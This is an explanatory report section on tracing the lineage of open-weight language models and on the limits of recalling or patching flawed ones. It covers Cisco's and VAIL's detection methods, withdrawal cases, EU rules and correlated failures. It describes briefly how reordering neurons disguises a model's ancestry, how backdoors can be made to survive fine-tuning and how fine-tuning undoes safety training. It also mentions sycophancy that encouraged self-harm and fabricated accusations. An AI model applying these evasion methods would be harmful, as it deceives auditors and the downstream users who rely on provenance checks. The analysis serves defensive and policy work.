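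Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this comparison by reordering the neurons in a layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match. The model's output stays the same, but its weights no longer line up with those of the base. The kit also compares the lengths of the token embeddings and the geometric relations between them, which are harder to disturb because they stay the same if every embedding's entries are reordered in the same way.

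The kit computes tokenizer similarity but leaves it out of the final score. Unrelated models can share a tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia use the same one but have no weights in common, and Qwen uses OpenAI's vocabulary without descending from an OpenAI model.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated. The related pairs included fine-tuned, quantized and distilled models, and the unrelated pairs included independent reproductions of well-known designs. The kit misclassified four pairs. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which imply three missed relationships and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary, though such changes explain a missed relationship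 better than a false match.

One false match among 56 unrelated pairs is a rate of about 1.8%. At that rate, comparing a model with 150 unrelated base models, about the number in Cisco's initial database, would produce two or three false matches. But one error is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Cisco also chose the pairs itself, and the difficult cases it lists don't include deliberate attempts to hide a model's descent.

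### Testing for independent training

A statistical independence test estimates how often two independently trained models would be at least as similar as the two being compared. The test relies on neuron order being arbitrary in a model trained from random starting weights. If two models were trained independently, one model's neuron order should match the other model no better than a random order would. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

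The tester measures the similarity of the two models, then shuffles one model's neurons *N* times and measures it again each time. If *r* of the shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original, the *p*-value is

(*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

When none of 999 shuffled versions is as similar as the original, *p* is 0.001. Independently trained models would produce such a result only once in 1,000 tests.

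A low *p*-value is strong evidence that the models are related, but it doesn't show which is the parent, or whether both descend from a third model. This simple form of the test fails if someone has reordered the derivative's neurons, unless the tester first matches them to the other model's neurons.

### Behavioral fingerprints and the Nemotron models

Behavioral fingerprinting compares models by what they do instead of by their weights. VAIL, a company that develops such fingerprints, runs each model on the same fixed input and records the model's scores for possible next tokens. From these scores, VAIL builds a simplified linear description of the model's behavior and condenses it into a list of numbers. It then rates the similarity of two models' lists from 0 to 1.

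Chang and colleagues, the Cisco and VAIL researchers who found so many Qwen descendants among NVIDIA's Nemotron models, tested in the same study whether both companies' methods could detect that ancestry. They checked the results against NVIDIA's documentation. For each Nemotron model, they found the most similar models in a catalog and calculated what share were Qwen models. Cisco's weight comparison used the nearest 15 models in a catalog of 184, and VAIL's fingerprints used the nearest 100 in a catalog of 1,159.

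| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share, Cisco's method | Qwen share, VAIL's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalog* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Qwen models were 1.74 times as common near the Qwen-based Nemotron models as in Cisco's whole catalog (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). In VAIL's catalog, the ratio was 1.89 (1.53 to 2.24). Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. When the researchers randomly reassigned the results among the groups 100,000 times, an ordering at least as strong came up once for VAIL's method and never for Cisco's.

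Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, were not unusually close to Qwen by either method, so Qwen's large presence in the catalogs can't explain the result by itself. When the researchers combined all the Nemotron models regardless of ancestry, the ratio fell to 1.46 for VAIL and 1.27 for Cisco. Cisco's interval of 0.99 to 1.56 just included 1, which would mean no effect.

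Ratios of 1.74 and 1.89 are modest for models that began as Qwen models. The counting method may be part of the reason. A Qwen-based Nemotron model may be closest to other Qwen-based Nemotron models, which count as NVIDIA's and so take up places among the closest matches without raising Qwen's share.

The results are also much clearer for groups than for single models. By VAIL's method, the Qwen share for individual Qwen-based models ranged from 0 to 54%, so at least one documented descendant had no Qwen model among its nearest 100. By Cisco's method, the share ranged from 7 to 33% both for Qwen-based models and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a reader couldn't tell from a share of 20% which kind a model was. Comparing a model directly with its suspected parent should be far more informative.

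A model can also behave like another without being descended from it. Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights were somewhat closer to Qwen than expected when measured with VAIL's method, but not when measured with Cisco's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which might have made the Nemotron models behave more like Qwen. Chang and colleagues mention this explanation but can't distinguish its effect from that of differences between the catalogs and methods.

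They also caution that neither catalog is a random sample, that several Nemotron models come from the same series and so aren't fully independent, and that the documentation may be incomplete. Each company was testing its own technology, and both would benefit if buyers began to demand such tests. It is encouraging that two different methods agree, but replication by researchers with no stake in either would be more convincing.

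### Who can run each test

| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared parentage | The model's page | The publisher may leave out or misstate the parent |
| Weight comparison | Both models' weights | Fails after extreme changes, and possibly after deliberate disguise |
| Independence test | Both models' weights | Doesn't show which model is the parent |
| Behavioral fingerprint (VAIL's) | Scores for possible next tokens on chosen inputs | Models can behave alike without common descent |

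Anyone can compare the weights of two published models, and Cisco's kit can do it without a graphics processor. But outsiders can't compare weights if a company keeps its derivative private, as Airbnb does. VAIL's method doesn't require the weights, but it needs detailed scores that many commercial services don't provide.

An outsider who can see only a model's written answers has to rely on weaker clues. Land and Bartolo looked for strings that a suspected ancestor couldn't repeat, but this clue is unreliable if unrelated models share a tokenizer. Cai and colleagues used under-trained tokens to plant a secret question and answer in a model, but this method helps only developers who do it before release.

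Cisco has also opened a public catalog that links models by measured similarity instead of declared parentage (Techzine, *Cisco Provenance Explorer checks LLMs' origins*). It covers nearly 900 models, about 0.03% of those on Hugging Face.

### A bill of materials for models

Because outsiders can't test private models, several proposals would require or encourage sellers to disclose a model's ancestry. Software companies already use bills of materials, which list a program's components so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Cisco points out that a model's dependencies are harder to see than a program's because they are in the learned weights.

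Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's bill of materials could record:

- its base model, any merges and the methods used to modify it
- major datasets, including the models that generated any synthetic data
- teacher models, and reward models that scored its answers during training
- licenses and training services
- anyone who can still access or update the model after deployment

The list for TensorBlock's quantized copy of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B would name both the Qwen base and DeepSeek-R1-0528, the source of the training answers. Hugging Face's family tree for the file leaves out DeepSeek's role. With the list, the owner of a system that runs the file would know to test for any flaw researchers found in either model.

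The House committees also recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for documenting where models come from, but their purpose is to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, so they need to know a model's national origin. Chang and colleagues argue that knowing a model's origin is enough to answer only some questions. Whether a foreign company can read users' data depends mainly on who hosts and updates the model, whereas an inherited flaw depends on the model's weights and training. A Qwen derivative on Airbnb's American servers therefore raises much more concern about inherited flaws than about foreign access to data.

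A bill of materials would probably help most with companies like Anysphere, which know what they built on and sell the result to others. It would help less with the many individuals who publish derivatives with little documentation. If one of them omits the parent, everyone who builds on that model may unknowingly pass on an incomplete list. Comparing weights can sometimes identify the missing parent, but only if someone has access to both sets of weights and thinks to compare them. Even a complete list shows only where a flaw could have come from, so the owner of each derivative would still have to test for it.

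## What recalling or repairing a released model would take

When a test finds a serious inherited flaw in a model, who can remove or repair it depends on who controls the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

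### Who can carry out each step

For an open-weight model, nobody is in a position to stop distribution, find every copy, warn the users and repair what they run.

The developer can delete its own repository, and a site such as Hugging Face can take down copies that others uploaded. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, a 2022 discussion of a takedown request for an image generator, a Hugging Face representative marked the repository as legally disputed and reserved the right to disable it.

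A site can easily find exact copies of a model because identical files have the same hash, a short number computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so to find fine-tuned or quantized versions, the site would have to compare weights or rely on uploaders to declare the base model. It can't search for copies on a company's own servers.

Warnings about a flawed model are harder to deliver than warnings about cars or medicines. Hugging Face knows which accounts published derivatives, but people can download most models without logging in. Those people would have to hear about the flaw from the news and know that their product contains the model. Cursor's customers, for example, did not know which base model Composer 2 came from.

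| Where the flaw is | Who can stop distribution | Who can find it | Who can warn users | Who can remove or repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that people use through a host's servers | The host | The host | The host, through customer accounts | The host, for all its customers at once |
| Adapter that downloads its base when it loads | The adapter's publisher, or the site that hosts either part | Anyone, if the adapter names its base | The site can reach the publisher but few of the users | Whoever controls the hosted base, unless the user has a saved copy |
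| Merged derivative that contains the base's weights | Its publisher or the site | Anyone who can compare the weights | Its publisher, if it knows the users | The publisher or each user, by rebuilding or patching the model |
| Private copy or derivative | Only the owner | Only the owner | The developer, by a public announcement | Only the owner |

### How far withdrawing a base reaches

A developer can affect other people's derivatives mainly when those derivatives are adapters. An adapter usually comes with a configuration file that names its base model. When someone loads the adapter, the software uses a saved copy of the base if it finds one and otherwise downloads it from the named repository. If the developer has deleted that repository, the download fails and the adapter won't work.

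The developer could also put corrected weights in the same repository. Adapters built on the model would then compute *W*(fixed) + *BA* instead of *W* + *BA*, so one upload could repair many adapters without their makers doing anything. About 70% of public Qwen derivatives are adapters, so this method looks powerful.

Its actual reach is probably much smaller. The software keeps a copy of the base after the first download, so a server that already runs the adapter may never need the repository again. Careful companies also specify an exact version of the base so that an unannounced change can't break their product, and this would also keep out a repair. Nor would the repair reach any adapter that its maker had merged into the base's weights before publishing. A user whose download fails can edit the configuration file to name another copy of the base, if one exists.

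### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later. The team explained in a post on X, reproduced by FavTutor, that it had "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing and was completing it. Microsoft had not announced any particular flaw in the models.

Within a few hours, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company ever asked anyone to take down a copy. Deleting the original repository was not enough, but we don't know how well a determined effort to remove the copies would have worked.

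One copy was on the servers of OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the company put the model into service at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept it available as an experimental model and ran its own toxicity tests. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", because the largest WizardLM-2 model was a derivative of Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral AI. A customer who read about the withdrawal of WizardLM-2 would not have recognized the model from that name. But as a single company in control of its own servers, OctoAI could have switched the model off for all its customers in minutes.

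### Stable Diffusion 1.5: deleted after nearly two years

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image generator from 2022, trained on images from LAION, a public index of web images and captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION contained links to suspected child sexual abuse imagery, and that an older version of Stable Diffusion was the most popular model for generating explicit images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, LAION took its index down immediately and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with more than 2,000 links removed. Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw those models from distribution.

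The day before LAION's announcement, Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face repository. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still public, so its stated reason may not be the whole explanation. Runway did not present the deletion as a recall or ask users to stop running the model.

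The deletion did break software that loaded the model by name. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, a discussion of an add-on that needs Stable Diffusion 1.5, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told other users that the base model was gone and that they should use another. Adapters and similar add-ons would likely break in the same way for users who have no saved copy of the base.

The withdrawal was easy to get around. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, another user, aki0327, wanted the deleted model in order to fine-tune it, and a reply pointed to a different repository with the same content, so withdrawing the original did not stop people from making new derivatives. The replacement repository had the same model name under a different account, and its Hugging Face listing showed 2.36 million downloads in late 2025. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, ZXC172 offered another copy as an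 archive. The hosting company DeepInfra still listed the model in September 2025, on its page *Stable-Diffusion-v1-5*.

These copies were public and on well-known services, whereas recall is usually said to fail because copies sit on private disks. Hugging Face could have found the identical files by their hashes and disabled them. It evidently let the main replacement stay up for more than a year, so the case is better evidence of what people tried than of what was technically possible.

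However, removing a model from one site may only move it to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after payment processors pressured the sharing site Civitai into banning models made to imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. An effective recall would need the major sites to act on a shared list of files and keep checking new uploads against it.

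### Gemma: removed from one service, still available to download

On October 31, 2025, Google withdrew its open-weight Gemma models from AI Studio, a website where developers can try models. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, notes that Google was vague about its reasons, but that Senator Marsha Blackburn had published a letter to the company the same day. Gemma had generated false accusations of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that did not exist.

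The weights stayed available for download. Blackburn objected to this in a second letter, which her office quotes in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into "hundreds of downstream applications" and that the model had "not been contained". She was a party to the dispute, but she appears to be right about this, because closing a website can't change a file on somebody else's computer. Her claim that more than 200 million people downloaded Gemma is much less reliable, since the figure probably counts downloads rather than people.

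According to Blackburn, Google replied that such false statements are unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficiently reduced the risk. The second claim has some merit, since people who wanted a quick answer about a politician were more likely to use a website than to download weights. The removal may have prevented many of the most casual uses, but it did nothing for users of derivatives.

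Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini, Google's closed model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem. That does not follow if Gemini's better answer came from web search or from a filter outside the model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can release such tools with open weights, but that anyone running the model can switch them off. A repair therefore has to be in the weights for every derivative to inherit it.

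### The comparison with Huawei's equipment

The two House committee chairs who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they recall that the House intelligence committee warned about this equipment in 2012. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. According to Smalley's summary of their warning, removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

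The comparison is reasonable about timing, because replacing anything is harder once other systems depend on it, but it is a poor guide to cost. Most of the expense of replacing a radio network comes from buying equipment and sending crews to install it. Replacing one language model with another can be as simple as changing a setting, or it can take months of testing and new fine-tuning. DoorDash's estimates for its own Chinese models covered that range.

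In other respects, recalling models would be harder than recalling radios. A radio is in one place and its owner knows who made it. The chairs themselves write that tracing derivatives is far harder than locating equipment. A carrier that removes a radio is finished with it, but anyone can download a deleted model again.

Congress paid to remove Huawei's equipment because of who made it, so no repair would have been enough. But if the concern with a Qwen derivative is an inherited flaw, a company could keep the model once someone had fixed the flaw.

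### What EU law can order

*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make binding any commitments the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk. A developer could presumably offer to publish a corrected model as one of these commitments.

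These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that they include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher amount applies, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

The meaning of "recall" for an open-weight model is unclear. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act has no separate definitions for models. A developer could fairly easily satisfy the definition of withdrawal by deleting its repositories, but it cannot disable copies on other people's servers. The word "aims" suggests that a serious attempt might still be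 enough to count as a recall.

The European Commission's requests go to providers, but most makers of derivatives do not count as providers of a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Even then, their documentation duties cover only the changes and the new training data.

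That threshold is very high. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so for full fine-tuning of the same model, compute is proportional to the number of tokens. Alibaba reported pretraining Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train on about six trillion to reach the threshold. If the five million answers in NVIDIA's data for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would be 50 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the original training. Even ten passes would be far below the threshold.

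According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who can't estimate the compute used to train the original model uses a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For a model with 14 billion weights, the lower figure corresponds to training on about 400 billion tokens, more than most people who fine-tune a model will use.

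The rules are also lighter for many base models. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to document them for the companies that build on them, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Qwen2.5-14B used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ by the same rough formula. Providers of models placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025, including Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply.

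Another part of the Act can apply to companies that use derivatives. The Commission's summary in *Article 83* explains that national authorities can order the recall or withdrawal of a high-risk AI system if its provider fails to correct certain formal violations, such as missing documentation. This could cover a derivative built into a hiring tool, however little its maker fine-tuned it. But Cornelißen notes that lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028.

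So far, enforcement has consisted of requests for information. The EU's AI Office sent the first formal requests to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, when asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month. Developers run most of the models involved themselves, so even a recall in these cases would leave open how these powers apply to published weights.

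### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the original developer of a large AI model to take reasonable care that its derivatives did not cause or enable critical harms, such as mass-casualty attacks. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its definition of a derivative included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Anyone who exceeded that compute threshold and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning would have become the developer of a new covered model.

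The bill also required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Critics feared that this would make open release impossible, because developers cannot shut down copies held by other people. The final text limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controls, so even if Newsom had signed the bill, it would not have required developers to recall published weights. It would have put pressure on them before release, through their responsibility for what derivatives might do.

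Neither of the two state laws that followed requires developers to be able to recall a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a shorter deadline for reports. A report could lead officials to issue a warning, but the laws do not require developers to notify people who run derivatives. They also cover only severe incidents, so a glitch token or a habit of repeating official Chinese positions would not qualify.

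### What licenses allow

A license could in principle require users to install corrections or stop using a withdrawn model, which these laws do not, but many popular licenses rule this out. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to anyone who follows its terms. Microsoft released the largest WizardLM-2 model under Apache 2.0, so people who re-uploaded it after the withdrawal were probably within their rights.

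Meta's Llama licenses let the company end the agreement with a user who violates it, and that user must then delete the model. A defect in the model is not a violation by the user, so Meta can't use this clause to recall a flawed version from users who comply with the license.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a more ambitious license, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, under which the licensor kept the right to update the model "through electronic means" and users had to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Google's first terms for Gemma included a similar provision about using the latest version. Such provisions had little practical force for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its files have no mechanism for receiving updates and its license also granted an irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model. Runway deleted the model without naming a corrected version for users to switch to.

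A license clause requiring updates might be more effective if the developer published a repair at the same time, because companies with legal departments tend to follow license terms. The clause would still depend on each maker of a derivative passing the obligation on, and many derivatives have a different license from their parent model.

### Patching a derivative by adding a difference

To carry a correction over to a full-size derivative, its maker could repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base, but this requires the original data and settings, which the maker may have lost. A cheaper method is to calculate how the correction changed the base and add the same change to the derivative:

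θ_new = θ_derivative + (θ_fixed − θ_base),

where each θ is the full list of a model's weights. The difference in parentheses is the patch. No training is required, and anyone with the three sets of weights can do the calculation, including a site that hosts the derivative. If the developer made the correction with an adapter, the patch is a small file.

Suppose a linear model has three weights, one each for law, finance and Chinese politics. The weight for Chinese politics should be 1 but is −3 in the base model, and a company has fine-tuned that model on law.

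| | Law | Finance | Chinese politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_base | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| θ_fixed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| θ_derivative | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| θ_new | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The patched model keeps its legal training and loses the flaw because fine-tuning and the correction changed different weights. If the company had already corrected the flaw itself, the patch would change the model's third weight from 1 to 5, an error in the opposite direction. A patch can therefore damage a derivative that didn't need it, so the owner has to test for the flaw first.

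Patching a derivative of a real network is also difficult because the effect of one weight depends on others. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by *a* × *b*. The base has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, so it doubles every input. The correct factor is 1, so the developer fixes the base by lowering *b* to 1. Meanwhile, fine-tuning has changed a derivative's weights to *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, which still doubles every input. Applying the developer's patch to the derivative subtracts 1 from *b*, so it outputs zero for every input.

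If fine-tuning changed the weights by *ε* and the patch changes them by *δ*, their combined effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects by about *ε*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This error is small when either change is small or when the two changes act on unrelated parts of the network. The best case is therefore light fine-tuning followed by a narrow correction.

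Experiments on related problems are encouraging. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary tasks, which weakened its safety training. They then added a safety vector, the difference between a safety-trained model and a version with that training undone. This cut the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models, while preserving most of their performance on the new tasks. However, the method restored safety training that the base model already had, which may be easier than removing a flaw that was always there.

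In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Pin-Jie Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the patch formula across model versions. They took the change that Meta's post-training had made to Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 8B. Here Llama 3.0's chat version is the derivative and Llama 3.1 is the corrected base. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose by 10.7 percentage points over the pretrained-only model and exceeded that of Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1. The method worked best when the two versions were linearly connected, meaning that models with weights between theirs also perform well. The experiment shows that a derivative can keep working when its base is replaced, but it measured only abilities, so it doesn't show that the replacement would remove a flaw.

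The formula has some strict requirements:

- The correction must start from the old base. If the developer retrains from scratch, the neurons of the two models no longer correspond, and the difference is meaningless as a patch.
- The derivative must have the same architecture and the same token numbering as its base.
- A distilled student can't use a patch made for its teacher, because its weights have no counterparts there.
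- For a quantized model, it is safer to patch the full-precision version and quantize again, since a small correction can vanish in rounding.

Merged models can also be patched if someone knows which models were merged and in what proportions. If both parents descend from the flawed base, their average needs the full patch. If only one parent has the flaw and contributes 30% of the weights, the merged model needs 30% of the patch.

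Later fine-tuning may also undo a patch. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that uses adapters to scramble a model's internal activations when it processes dangerous text. The method suppressed knowledge of biological threats well at first, but it quickly became ineffective after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles. A derivative repaired by a similar method could regain its flaw the next time its owner trained it.

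### Filtering the pretraining data

Because post-training repairs are so easily undone, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the unwanted knowledge out of the model from the start. They compiled a list of terms from papers on biological threats and searched the pretraining data for documents containing at least two of those terms. Their strictest filter discarded all such documents, about 8.4% of the pretraining text. A milder version used a small classifier to review documents flagged in the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

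The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. Their knowledge of biological threats did not change after the same fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles that defeated circuit breaking. Filtering is therefore a safeguard that derivatives inherit, just as they inherit flaws, because later training on other subjects does not remove it.

A determined person can still teach a filtered model what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since an existing research dataset and test on the subject cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as would happen if a model had a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The models were fairly small and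 had no chat training, and the researchers measured knowledge with test questions, so larger chat models might behave differently.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for knowledge than for dispositions. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which removing text about whole scientific fields left models durably ignorant of them, whereas removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to give dangerous technical help but can be rude or compliant without them. Tice and colleagues did change a disposition through pretraining data, but by adding text about well-behaved AI. To prevent a bad disposition, developers may therefore have to add good examples as well as remove bad ones.

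Developers have to make these choices before pretraining, when they may not know which flaws will matter. Casper and colleagues therefore also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives outsiders limited access to a model before publishing its weights. If Microsoft had done this with WizardLM-2, it could have finished the toxicity test while it still controlled every copy.

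## The argument that open release puts a flaw beyond recall

Critics of open release argue that publishing a model's weights can turn one defect into a large failure that nobody is able to reverse. The argument has five premises:

1. A serious flaw can go unnoticed when a developer releases a model.
2. The flaw survives fine-tuning.
3. Derivatives do work that matters.
4. The flaw can show itself in many derivatives at once.
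5. Nobody can find and fix them all.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, warns that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its vulnerabilities, that its developer can't guarantee that anyone will install an update, and that nobody can withdraw every copy. Some developers of open models share the concern. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the "propagation of flaws" among the accident risks of open release. Tse, Galeev and their colleagues work at the AI safety organization Concordia AI and at Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models.

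### From a missed flaw to a consequential one

Backdoors are the best reason to think a serious flaw can go unnoticed, since nobody can test every possible trigger. Defenders of open release reply that publication brings in many more testers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes this case, pointing out that only a closed model's developer can examine its inner workings. But outside testers usually start after release, when people have already copied the weights, so their work helps people still choosing a base model more than those who have already built on it.

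Under-trained tokens usually survive fine-tuning, but simple backdoors often don't, and extensive post-training can replace most of a model's sycophantic weak points. A critic of open release can answer that one serious flaw is enough, and that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. This is a good answer, but it limits the argument to deliberate attacks and certain defects from pretraining.

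Derivatives already do important work. Airbnb's customized Qwen models handle tens of thousands of exchanges a day. In the foreword published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairs of the two House committees say that models inside company networks now summarize customer records and carry out automated tasks. In July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own systems, it relied on a derivative, NVIDIA's quantized version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, according to Brookings.

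Most public derivatives have hardly any users, so the number of derivatives is a poor measure of the danger. A critic of open release can reply that a few heavily used ones are enough to cause serious harm, but this weakens the claim that nobody can fix them all. If a few hundred derivatives are used for most of the consequential work, their owners could remove most of the danger, provided they learn of the flaw.

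### Why failing together is different

Suppose 1,000 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing this year. About ten will fail, and the number will usually be between four and 16. Now suppose the systems' only fault is a shared flaw that has a 1% chance each year of making them all fail. The average is still ten failures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 none fail, and in the other year all 1,000 do. Hospitals, banks or customer service departments that could cover for ten failed systems may be unable to cover for 1,000.

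A retention rate of 60% could mean two things for this argument. Fine-tuning might remove the flaw completely from 40% of the derivatives and leave it intact in the rest. Or the base model might have many weak points, and every derivative might keep the same 60% of them.

| What the systems share | Chance of a joint failure | Systems that fail in it | Average failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
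| Nothing | Negligible | Usually 4–16 fail separately | 10 |
| One flaw, in all 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| One flaw, in 60% of derivatives | 1% | 600 | 6 |
| The same 60% of weak points | 0.6% | 1,000 | 6 |

The average falls to six in both cases, but fine-tuning makes the joint failure smaller in one and rarer in the other. An overall retention rate can't distinguish the two cases, which is another reason to compare derivatives question by question.

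A formula in Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gives the number of independent systems that would average out errors as well as a correlated group does:

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two systems' failures. If a rare event strikes whichever derivatives still have the flaw, and each keeps it independently with the same probability, *ρ* is roughly equal to that probability. With *ρ* at 0.6, 1,000 derivatives are worth about 1.7 independent systems. If only 10% kept the flaw, a joint failure would strike 100 systems instead of 600, but the 1,000 would still be worth only about ten independent ones. Low retention therefore limits the size of a joint failure much more than it restores independence.

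Derivatives that share a flaw will not necessarily fail at the same time. If 600 derivatives each give bad advice in one answer out of 100, users will encounter scattered errors at a steady rate. For many derivatives to fail at once, something has to reach them within a short time, such as a news story, a date or a newly published attack. Attacks are the most plausible cause, because prompts that defeat a base model's safeguards also work unusually well on its derivatives.

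### Monoculture without a shock

Researchers call heavy reliance on one model or algorithm a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can do harm even without any such shock. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm can use its own judgment or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's judgment and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though their combined hires would be worse than if both had used their own judgment.

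For example, suppose two firms hire in turn from three applicants, only one of them good. Each firm's own judgment ranks the good applicant first half the time, and second or third with equal probability otherwise. If the firms judge independently, one of them hires the good applicant 81.25% of the time. The algorithm ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet if both use it, one of them hires the good applicant only 80% of the time, because when the first firm makes a mistake, the second is less likely to correct it using the same ranking than using an independent one.

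The loss here is small, and may usually be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Neither result covers a flaw that makes every system fail badly on the same day.

### How correlated models' errors are

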